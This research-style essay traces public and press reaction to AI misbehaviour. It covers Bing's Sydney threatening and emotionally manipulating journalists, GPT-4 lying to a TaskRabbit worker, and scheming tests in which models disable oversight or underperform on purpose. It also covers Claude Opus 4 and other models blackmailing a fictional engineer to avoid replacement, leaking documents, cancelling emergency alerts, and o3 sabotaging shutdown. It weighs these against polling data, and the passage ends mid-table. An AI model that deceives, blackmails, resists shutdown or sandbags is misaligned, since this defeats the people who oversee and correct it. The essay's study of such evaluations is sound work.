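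Journalists had similar experiences. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) describes how the chatbot called Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press ugly and short, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. The chatbot declared its love for Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, and insisted that he did not love his spouse. Roose published the transcript and said on his podcast that he had lost a night's sleep over it. Mollman (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the conversation left him "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened". The chatbot also told journalists at The Verge that it was spying on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, though Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) noted that it almost certainly could not.

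The chatbot could search the web and write text, but it could not carry out its threats, and von Hagen told TIME he did not feel at risk.

Microsoft first responded on 15 February with *The new Bing & Edge*, a cheerful account of the first week. Testers had given 71% of the AI's answers a thumbs up. In sessions of 15 or more questions, however, the chatbot could lose track of which question it was answering, or imitate the user's tone in "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft wrote that most people would never see this because it took a lot of prompting.

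Two days later Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day. It said most users found their answers within five exchanges. Users of a Bing forum noticed that the chatbot now also refused to discuss itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*.

Many of the people who cared most about the chatbot wanted the old version back. An Ars Technica report quoted in *Microsoft limits long conversations to address “concerns being raised”* described fans who were unhappy that Microsoft had "lobotomized" it. Microsoft soon raised the limits to six exchanges per conversation and 60 a day, after what Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* called a backlash on social media. It later raised them again, to 10 and 120. By then Bing had reached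 100 million daily users, partly because of the chatbot, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*. The threats had evidently not put many people off, although that figure also counted people who used Bing only for web search.

### Dangerous, funny or provoked?

TIME took the gravest view, calling the threats "a sign of worse to come". It interviewed Connor Leahy, who as a student had kept his copy of GPT-2 private and now ran Conjecture, an AI safety company. "Sydney is a warning shot," he said, using a term that Gwern thinks describes a conclusion rather than an event. Leahy did not think this chatbot could do much damage. He worried that nobody had programmed the threats or could explain them, and that companies were racing to build more capable systems of the same kind. The American Spectator's *Bing's New AI Assistant Went Rogue* expressed hope that the episode would become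 a "Sputnik moment" and send many researchers into AI safety.

Specialists who agreed that the behaviour was bad disagreed about what it showed. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger started a long forum discussion with his post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He was surprised that the chatbot seemed so poorly fine-tuned (fine-tuning is the extra training that turns a text predictor into a well-behaved assistant). His "scary hypothesis" was that such failures are harder to remove from larger, more capable models, which would make the problem worse as AI improved.

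A commenter in the same thread suggested that Microsoft had taken a new OpenAI model and skipped the stage in which human raters reward good answers and penalise bad ones. He later cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. Another commenter called this "arrogant, dangerous incompetence", but found it somewhat reassuring, because it would mean that Sydney was not evidence that the usual safety training fails in bigger models. Someone who accepted this explanation might trust Microsoft less without thinking AI any more dangerous, while someone who accepted Hubinger's hypothesis would have reason to fear the technology whoever built it.

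Other people were enjoying themselves. The Verge reported in *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar* that "plenty of people are enjoying watching Bing go wild", and Willison found the transcripts "darkly entertaining". The joke lasted until at least August 2024, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was still posting "FREE SYDNEY".

Laughter is weak evidence that people were unworried, though. Users of MetaFilter, a general-interest forum, began the thread *Watch an AI have an identity crisis* (2023) on 14 February, before Roose's transcript appeared. In the first few hours, a joke in the voice of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, got 48 favourites from other users. A transcript in which the chatbot seemed distressed at losing its memories got 43, and a comment accusing its makers of "damn-near-criminal negligence", because a suicidal teenager might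 ask it for help, got 26. One user expressed both amusement and fear. They joked about the chatbot launching nuclear weapons, experimented with ChatGPT, and reported within the hour, "my skin is legitimately crawling right now".

Microsoft's preferred explanation was that users had provoked the chatbot. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told NPR that the company had seen "literally a handful of examples" among the million people testing it by then. There is a good technical case for this view. A language model continues whatever text is in front of it, and after two hours of chat that text is mostly the conversation itself. A passage that Willison (2023) posted on 20 February called this a "hall of mirrors", in which a testy user gets testy replies. *The AI Mirror Test* (2023), an essay from The Verge, argued that chatbots are autocomplete tools trained on human writing, including science fiction,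 and that good mimicry does not make them sentient.

But provocation does not explain every case. In one widely shared exchange, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and told them they had "not been a good user". When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help with buying a rake, the chatbot gave him sensible advice and then went back to "I just want to love you". If it had only been mirroring him, it would have kept talking about rakes. A defender of the mirror theory can reply that the chatbot was also continuing its own earlier declarations of love, which is probably right, but that means the provocation came from the chatbot's own text.

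The low failure rate in Mehdi's figures bears on whether Bing was a tolerable product. Leahy, however, was asking whether its makers could control what they had built, and a few unexplained threats are enough to put that in doubt. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that releasing the chatbot to so many people in that way was plainly irresponsible, a criticism that did not depend on any theory of how it worked.

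Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term dangers of AI, did not fully side with Leahy. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he asked whether these were the first signs of the risks he had been describing and answered "yes and no". His best guess was that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story found in its training data and had not developed aims of its own. People already worried about AI could therefore follow the episode without concluding that their particular fear was coming true.

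Critics had accused GPT-2's developer of staging a scare to advertise its product, but this argument did not include that charge against Microsoft. The charge would have been less plausible against a company that limited its chatbot to five exchanges and talked about tone.

### A poll taken during the episode

On 17 February, the day Microsoft imposed its first limits, the polling firm Morning Consult began a three-day survey of 2,205 American adults. The firm reported in *AI-Powered Search Engines Driving Concerns Over Accuracy, Bias* that 63% worried that AI would encourage harmful behaviour, and nearly two in three were concerned that AI applications could learn to function independently of humans. The article gives these figures directly after describing Bing's threats, so readers could easily assume that the threats caused the worry.

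A single poll cannot show that, because it leaves open how many people would have given the same answers before 7 February.

The other answers give some reason to doubt that Sydney was the main cause. Three in four adults were concerned about personal data privacy, and seven in ten about misinformation and about foreign powers using AI against the United States. These worries have little to do with a chatbot that threatens people, yet they were more common than the two worries that are related to one. A majority of respondents were concerned about every item on the list except job losses in their own industry, which concerned 49%.

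Many respondents also knew little about chatbots. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding*, a companion memo, reports that half of adults had seen, read or heard at least something about them. Even if all of those adults were worried about harmful behaviour, another 13% of adults must have been worried despite having heard little or nothing about chatbots, so their worry is very unlikely to have come from Sydney.

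One in three respondents expected companies to develop AI responsibly, and more than two in five did not. The memo suggested that such doubts "could certainly swell" because of Bing's behaviour. Morning Consult was thus describing a possible future effect on trust, not one it had measured.

### What pollsters found in April

Two polls offer the best chance of comparing opinion before and after the episode. Monmouth University polled 805 Americans in January 2023, before Bing's chatbot appeared. In April, the research group Rethink Priorities asked similar questions of 2,444 adults, whom it recruited online and weighted to match the population.

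| | Monmouth, January 2023 | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Favour a federal agency to regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs | 55% | 70% |
| Oppose it | 41% | 21% |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good | 41% | 31% |
| Expect equal harm and good | 46% | 19% |
| Expect more good than harm | 9% | 48% |

A reader could cite the first row, where support for regulation is 15 points higher in April, as evidence that Sydney alarmed the public, or the last row, where optimism is 39 points higher, as evidence of the opposite. With samples of these sizes, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points in the first row, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference there, but the cause need not be a change of opinion.

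Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way no longer had to choose between a strong answer and "equal". The regulation questions were much closer in wording, so the rise there could be partly real. But the two organisations used different samples, and GPT-4 and the pause letter came out between the two polls.

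Rethink Priorities' survey also suggests that few people worried much about AI in their daily lives two months after Sydney. An estimated 72% worried a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and under 10% a lot or more. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which ranked below an asteroid impact. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, compared with 22% for fifty years.

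In a YouGov poll from the same spring, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because "concerned" could mean that a respondent thinks extinction is likely, thinks it would be terrible, or often worries about it. Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood and everyday worry separately and got low figures for both. Morning Consult's 63% has the same ambiguity as the YouGov figures.

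To check whether people were hiding their fear to avoid sounding unhinged, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. Some people may have underreported their fear, or people may just be bad at guessing what strangers think.

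Despite their low level of worry, people supported a pause on some kinds of AI research by 51% to 25%, even though the question mentioned that some technology leaders disagreed. YouGov had found support of 58% to 61%, but two of the three versions of its question included no opposing argument.

Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes a second comparison, over a longer period. The sociologist Jason Jones and the computer scientist Steven Skiena surveyed nearly 500 Americans in March 2021 and a different group of similar size in April 2023. They asked about artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a human can. By 2023, people believed more strongly that such a system was possible and were more firmly against giving it human rights. The researchers found no significant change in views on whether anyone should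 build it, which respondents weakly favoured in both surveys.

People had just seen Sydney plead, sulk and declare its love, which may have affected their answers about rights. But they had also had five months of ChatGPT, which the university names as the most notable development between the surveys. Google had closed the survey service that Jones and Skiena used in 2021, so they recruited the second group through Prolific, the same online pool that Rethink Priorities used, and some of the difference may come from the switch. The samples were also small. With groups of about 500, a shift of up to six points on a yes-or-no question could go undetected. Still, if Sydney and the warnings of that spring had turned the public sharply against building advanced AI, this survey should have detected it.

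### Where Pew's large rise falls

Pew Research Center has the longest useful series for this period. It asks people how they feel about AI's growing role in everyday life, and they can answer that concern outweighs excitement, that excitement outweighs concern, or that they feel both equally. The figures and dates below come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, published in August 2026.

| Dates of survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
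|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost the whole rise since 2021 falls between the second and third surveys, when the "more concerned" share went up by 14 points. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the earlier ones were about as precise, the margin for a change between any two would be about 2.5 points, so the jump is far too large to be chance and the small movements after 2023 are well within it. (In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a sentence about programs that recognise speech or pictures. That makes the first comparison less exact, but the wording had changed before the jump.)

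Most of the new concern seems to have come from people with mixed feelings. The "equally" group shrank by ten points and the "more excited" group by five. People can move from "equally" to "more concerned" because their fear has grown or their excitement has faded, and Pew's question does not distinguish the two or show what people are concerned about. Pew's researchers note that job loss was already one of the top reasons for concern in 2021.

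The trouble with crediting Sydney is how much else happened between the two surveys.

| Date | Event | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which gains 100 million monthly users in two months | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | | Pew: 38% more concerned |
| January 2023 | | Monmouth |
| Mid-February 2023 | Sydney's threats; Microsoft limits conversations | Morning Consult |
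| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model | |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | |
| April 2023 | | Rethink Priorities; Stony Brook |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reveals that he has left Google and warns of AI's dangers | |
| 30 May 2023 | Hinton, the heads of leading AI companies and many others sign a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction | |
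| 31 July–6 August 2023 | | Pew: 52% more concerned |

ChatGPT launched shortly before the December survey, but most of its eventual users first tried it in the months after the survey, and some of them presumably began to wonder about their jobs. Pew's two surveys can't show how much of the rise, if any, Sydney caused.

A rough calculation makes it hard to believe that Sydney caused the entire 14-point rise. In mid-February, only half of adults had heard at least something about chatbots. If Sydney had reached all of them and nobody else, it would have had to move more than a quarter of them, on balance, into the "more concerned" group and keep them there for over five months. Hinton's warning and the extinction statement were much more recent in August, and they were explicitly about the dangers of AI, whereas many people had taken Sydney as a joke.

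Sydney's threats could also have affected opinion indirectly, by making editors more willing to cover the pause letter five weeks later or readers more willing to believe it. Von Hagen told TIME that people had dismissed earlier warnings as the product of too much science fiction, but "now it's part of a consumer product, more people are noticing". If the threats did increase the letter's effect, the rise cannot be divided neatly among the events. There is no direct evidence that they did, but it seems at least as plausible as a large effect of the transcripts alone.

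Concern rose by similar amounts in every age group, which does not help identify the cause, because any of the big AI stories that year could have reached people of all ages. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30, by 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and by 16 in both older groups.

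The share of all adults who were "more concerned" barely changed after 2023, partly because opposite shifts among age groups offset each other. Among adults under 30, the share fell to 39% in 2024 and then rose to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. As concern rose among adults under 30, the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

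Nearly half of adults could still move into the "more concerned" group, so an upper limit doesn't explain the flat total either. But Pew's question would miss growing fear among people already in that group, because they have no stronger answer to give. The June 2025 survey followed Anthropic's first disclosure that Claude Opus 4 would resort to blackmail, and the June 2026 survey fell between the Mythos announcement and the Hugging Face breach. The share of Americans more concerned than excited did not differ from its 2023 level in either survey by more than chance could explain.

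## How were the blackmail tests and other laboratory disclosures received?

Microsoft had little control over which of Sydney's conversations became public, because users and journalists posted them. A developer that reports on its own tests, by contrast, chooses what to test, how to word the results and when to publish them. It usually publishes them on the day it releases the model, in a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A frightening result may therefore mean that the model is unusually dangerous, or that the developer looked harder for danger than its rivals did and was more willing to publish what it found.

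The best-known disclosure is Anthropic's report in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 often blackmailed an engineer in a test to avoid being replaced. The report drew heavy press coverage, and specialists argued for more than a year about whether the test meant anything. Polls show little sign that the report changed the public's view of AI, though they could have missed a modest effect.

### From system card to headline

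In March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the model had deceived a worker it hired through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites). When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. Two days after the model's release, Boing Boing (2023) listed the steps and joked that with cash and TaskRabbit "apparently anything is possible!" Vice noted that OpenAI had published only "the broad contours" of the experiment, but still called it a significant case study.

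*The TaskRabbit example*, a later account from the testers at ARC Evals, shows how much help the model had. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher clicked and typed for it and described each page in text. The model started with a TaskRabbit login, a false name, and a debit card with $250 on it. Its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. When logging in to that account required another CAPTCHA, the model planned to delegate it to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

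The transcript shows no such help at the point where GPT-4 lied. The model then gave the worker five stars and a 10% tip, but by that time the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test. The popular version was therefore right that GPT-4 lied to a real person, apparently without a hint to do so, but wrong if it implied that the model devised and carried out the scheme alone. ARC Evals wrote that the excerpt drew "more attention than we anticipated".

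In December 2024, OpenAI released its o1 model along with results from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals that their developers do not want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critical review from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes some of these tests. In one, Apollo gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve that goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. The model then found information suggesting that its developers had a conflicting goal. Models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism when they had the chance.

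In another test, Apollo told a model to advance mathematical research, but warned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored worse than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

Apollo's summary reported that o1 and four other models "demonstrate in-context scheming capabilities" and readily scheme. ("In-context" means the goal comes from the prompt, not from training.) Apollo also claimed in the paper that models "understand that they are scheming". This wording was already alarming, so journalists who wrote alarming stories about the results had little to add. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the popular press often reports such papers with great fanfare and references to Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

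The Claude Opus 4 system card was much more explicit about its test's limits. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values and was more capable, and more often when they implied that the replacement had different values.

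According to the same passage, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, but Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Anthropic called such extreme acts rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models. It did not believe its findings amounted to "a major new risk".

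The press coverage was accurate about the test but not about its importance. Nolan's (2025) headline, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, left out that the engineer was fictional, but the summary directly below mentioned "a fictional test". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported attempts "on multiple occasions", which makes them sound less frequent than the actual 84%. It also reported that Anthropic had, for the first time, placed a model at the third of its four risk levels, mainly because the model might help people make nuclear or biological weapons. A hurried reader could easily have thought that the blackmail was the reason.

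### The agentic misalignment study

A month later Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, conducted with researchers from University College London and elsewhere. Each test placed a model in a simulated setting where it acted on its own and could do something harmful to reach its goal. The study covered 16 models, including seven from Anthropic and others from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

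*Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the design of the blackmail test. The researchers gave each model control of an email account at an invented company and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model then read emails showing that the company was adopting "a global perspective" and would immediately replace the model, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. Other details discouraged milder responses. For example, the decision-makers were unavailable, and writing to them would not change their minds.

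Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, classified each response as attempted blackmail or not. A simple program then checked whether the email had gone to the right address and contained threatening words. The researchers counted a response as blackmail only if both the model and the program flagged it.

VentureBeat quotes one of the resulting emails, in which Claude told the fictional executive Kyle Johnson that his wife and the board would receive details of his affair unless he cancelled the model's 5 p.m. deletion. The table combines rates from VentureBeat and the TechCrunch report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*.

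| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted scenario) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted scenario) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted scenario) |

The last three rates can't be compared directly with the others because the scenario was different, but they show that a leading model did not always respond with blackmail.

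When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. Models still resorted to blackmail when the only threat was replacement by a better model with the same goals. All 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when their goals conflicted with the company's, even if nothing threatened their continued operation. When the instructions forbade using personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

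In another variation, the researchers asked Claude whether it was in a test or a real deployment. According to VentureBeat, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was being tested. This suggests that tests may understate the danger, because a model that recognises a test behaves better.

But the comparison is not a proper experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign the model's conclusion about whether a run was real. Whatever made it treat a run as real might also have made blackmail more likely in that run. Both rates are far below 96%, so asking the question itself seems to have reduced blackmail.

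In the study's most extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room during a life-threatening emergency, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs, at rates of up to 94%. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and thought it even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

### What Anthropic claimed and what people heard

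Anthropic called the similar results across different companies' models "a sign of a more fundamental risk" from AI agents, but did not claim that such behaviour was common. The researchers wrote that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and had seen no such behaviour in real use. When VentureBeat asked whether businesses currently faced this danger, the study's co-author Aengus Lynch replied "No", explaining that permission barriers kept most systems from taking such actions.

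Most of these qualifications appeared in the body of the news reports. Nolan quoted the one about binary choices at length in *Fortune*. But she also called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate, when it was only the lowest of the five on the chart Anthropic published. A chart caption in VentureBeat gives a range that starts at 65%. Anyone who read only *Fortune* would have thought that all 16 models resorted to blackmail in at least 79% of runs, which makes the result seem much more uniform than it was.

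Headlines were less faithful to the study. The website of the local television station FOX 29 ran *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. The legal site Lawfare published *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025), with the words "in recent simulations" in the line below the title. The researchers had encouraged such dramatic language by writing that models had "calculated" harmful behaviour "as the optimal path", so journalists were not solely responsible for it.

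The story also became less accurate as people retold it. In a May 2026 *Fortune* article, *'Maybe me too'*, Rogelberg (2026) wrote that Claude had "blackmailed users" as part of an experiment, although the article later explained that the company and the executive were fictional. On Fox Business, Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, claimed that every model had "burrowed into systems" that it had no permission to enter. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers had given the models access to the emails. A viewer who believed her would have come away fearing hacking, which the test did not examine.

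Critics often blame such misunderstandings on language that makes AI sound human. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such language in a survey experiment that randomly assigned Americans to read articles about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without humanlike terms. For example, one version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". These groups included 718 people after the researchers excluded those who did poorly on a reading test. The humanlike wording made little or no difference to readers' views on most questions, including AI's effect on society and whether safety testing works.

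This is some evidence that the verbs in headlines matter less than critics think. However, the researchers deliberately used neutral, explanatory articles. They did not compare "Claude blackmailed an engineer" with "Claude produced a threatening email", and the verb might matter more in a story about a threat.

Another 97 people read a packet of alarming articles about AI, which seems to have included Anthropic's article on the blackmail study. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change and no change, favoured a change by about 147,000 to 1 for views of AI's effect on society and by 37 to 1 for safety testing. The result on loss of human control was inconclusive.

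The packet had no comparison group of its own, and the questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading. Still, the result suggests that developers who publish alarming safety test results may lower people's confidence in safety testing.

### Were the tests too contrived?

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming to attempts to teach apes human language in the 1960s and 1970s. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her admirers believed she had coined a phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace then systematically analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. The field had relied on striking anecdotes and enthusiastic interpretation, and it collapsed after he published his results.

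The TaskRabbit story fits this comparison well, since a researcher supplied one of the model's thoughts. The reviewers also object that the transcript is not public. ARC Evals did publish much of it, but withheld the exact wording of the prompts, so outsiders can't rule out an earlier hint. The blackmail studies fit the comparison less well. Anthropic reported how often the models blackmailed someone, and included a condition in which they had no reason to. The models did almost no harm in that condition, which is good evidence that the threats to the models or their conflicting goals caused the blackmail, but it doesn't show that a model would behave this way in an ordinary office.

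The reviewers' objection to contrived scenarios is harder to answer. They argue that Anthropic removed the model's other options, put it under strong pressure, and then treated its choice of the one that remained as a sign of its character. They compare a model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence.

They also suggest testing whether a harmless story would produce the same inconsistency. For example, a model might waver between two desserts if a researcher told it to recommend one but also said that the other was better. They consider this formally equivalent to many scheming results, but it would frighten nobody.

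David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, made a similar argument more bluntly in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He claimed that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result", and that the model was only following instructions. He added that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

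These points are not equally strong. The lack of real cases does not contradict Anthropic, which had reported the same thing in June 2025. The claim about instructions is partly right, because the researchers told the models to pursue a goal. But models also resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs after being told not to use personal affairs as leverage, which is hard to describe as obedience. It would also be a little worrying if the dessert model recommended another dessert after a clear order to recommend the first, at least if people relied on it to follow orders.

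The number of revisions matters more. Suppose that only one in a hundred scenarios of this general kind would lead to blackmail, and that a team independently tries 200 of them. The chance of finding at least one that works is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

So a determined team would probably find a successful scenario even if such scenarios were rare, and the researchers presumably improved their chances by learning from each attempt. Finding one is therefore weak evidence of how common they are. But the same scenario also produced high rates of blackmail in several other companies' models, so the researchers probably hadn't just found a quirk of Claude.

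The post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the scenario was artificial and that its prompts took hundreds of iterations. The poster argues that the test was meant to find out whether models can behave this way, and in what circumstances, rather than what they usually do. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks contrived tests are useless. But the poster also misread the results carelessly, as some journalists did, and wrote that all models had rates above 80%, which is wrong even for the five on Anthropic's chart.

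Rare circumstances can also matter if people use AI agents often enough. If agents handled 100 million office tasks a year, and one task in ten million put an agent in a position like Claude's, there would be ten such cases a year. At a rate of 80%, about eight of them would end in blackmail. These numbers are invented, and the true frequency could be zero. The LessWrong poster suggests asking people to try to provoke the behaviour and timing how long they take, which would at least measure how difficult it is. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs and under precisely what circumstances. They say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

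*Good Models, Bad Choices* draws a more comforting conclusion from the same facts, arguing that current safeguards must be working fairly well if it takes a skilled team to make models behave this badly. Salib, by contrast, introduced the study as a reason to stop treating "rogue AI" as science fiction. The disagreement is largely about whether companies will keep AI agents under close supervision. Someone who expects them to do so can reasonably treat the result as a curiosity, while someone who expects them to remove the supervision has more reason to worry.

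### Publicity, and the price of openness

Sacks's suspicion of headline-seeking has some support from inside Anthropic. In March 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a member of the company's alignment-science team, who had told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to give policymakers results that were "visceral enough to land with people" and would make the risk salient to those who had never considered it.

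Here the researchers admit that they wanted attention. An OpenAI employee similarly called the decision to withhold GPT-2 "symbolic", and in both cases a wish to influence people is compatible with sincere worry. A cynic might reply that fear also helps sell AI. The admission does not make the blackmail rates false, but it gives readers a reason to think that the researchers chose blackmail because it would make a vivid story, not because it was the most likely way for a model to cause harm.

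The May disclosure was risky if it was meant as an advertisement. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a backlash on social media, where critics complained that the results made people distrust both the new model and Anthropic. Much of the anger concerned a separate finding about what users called "ratting". Claude Opus 4 might lock someone out of a computer system or email the police and the press if that person gave it broad powers, told it to take initiative and then appeared to commit serious wrongdoing. Customers have reason to dislike this in a product, whatever they think of AI's long-term dangers.

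Specialists' reactions were often friendlier. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, called the system card a "treasure trove" and mocked the outrage over the model informing on users, pointing out that someone had quickly got small models from OpenAI and xAI to do the same. Willison recommended Anthropic's document to anyone who wanted "some enjoyable hard science fiction". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Goldman, valued the disclosures because people like him need them to keep track of the technology. These readers were interested or amused rather than frightened, but that does not mean they thought Anthropic had invented the problem.

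Goldman worried that companies would learn to keep quiet. She noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a leading-edge model, and that Google had published its document on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. A month after her article, Anthropic's study gave these two models blackmail rates of 80% and 95%. A reader who judged danger by the headlines of May 2025 would have thought Claude far worse than its competitors, when the main difference was that Anthropic had published its results first. (The June study helped to correct this impression, which of course also suited Anthropic.)

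Outside researchers with no model to sell have reported similar behaviour. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, said in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In March 2026, researchers at two University of California campuses reported that all seven models they tested had gone to great lengths to save another AI system from being switched off. Such results make it less plausible that companies invented the behaviour as marketing. The charge of groupthink remains, since Summerfield and colleagues argue that most of these papers come from a small, close-knit community that already expects very powerful AI soon.

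In May 2026, Anthropic said it had fixed the blackmail behaviour. According to Rogelberg, the company blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. It had retrained Claude on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, and taught it why some actions were better than others. Elon Musk asked in response whether the blackmail was therefore the fault of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, then added, "Maybe me too."

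This explanation partly supports the comparison with an actor, because it implies that Claude had learned to play a villainous AI from stories. But a model playing a villain can still send a real threat if it controls a real email account. And if the retraining worked, the contrived test was useful to Anthropic, whatever its effect on the public.

### What the polls can show

About three weeks after Anthropic published the system card, Pew's June 2025 survey found no rise in general concern. This is evidence against a large immediate effect, but the survey was too early to capture any effect of the *Agentic Misalignment* study, which appeared later that month.

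In October 2025, a Yahoo News/YouGov survey found much more fear of AI than polls had in 2023. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of the 1,770 American adults surveyed thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

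The Yahoo survey cannot show that two more years of alarming news, including the blackmail tests, made more people think extinction likely, because there is no earlier result on the same question. Rethink Priorities gave its respondents a deadline, while the question in the Yahoo survey, as SmarterArticles reports it, had none. Someone who thinks that AI might destroy humanity centuries from now could answer "not likely" to both of the 2023 questions and "somewhat likely" in 2025 without having changed their mind. YouGov's own poll from the spring of 2023 asked how concerned people were, not how likely they thought extinction was.

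It is also uncertain when most people heard of the blackmail. The press covered the story heavily in mid-2025, but Green, in *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*, writes that it caused "global alarm" only nine months after the system card, which would be around February 2026. His blog post is not strong evidence of when the public noticed, but if he is right, surveys from 2025 measured opinion before most of the alarm.

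Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans the same set of questions about AI since 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The table shows the latest changes, which were larger among young adults.

| Share of US adults who | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
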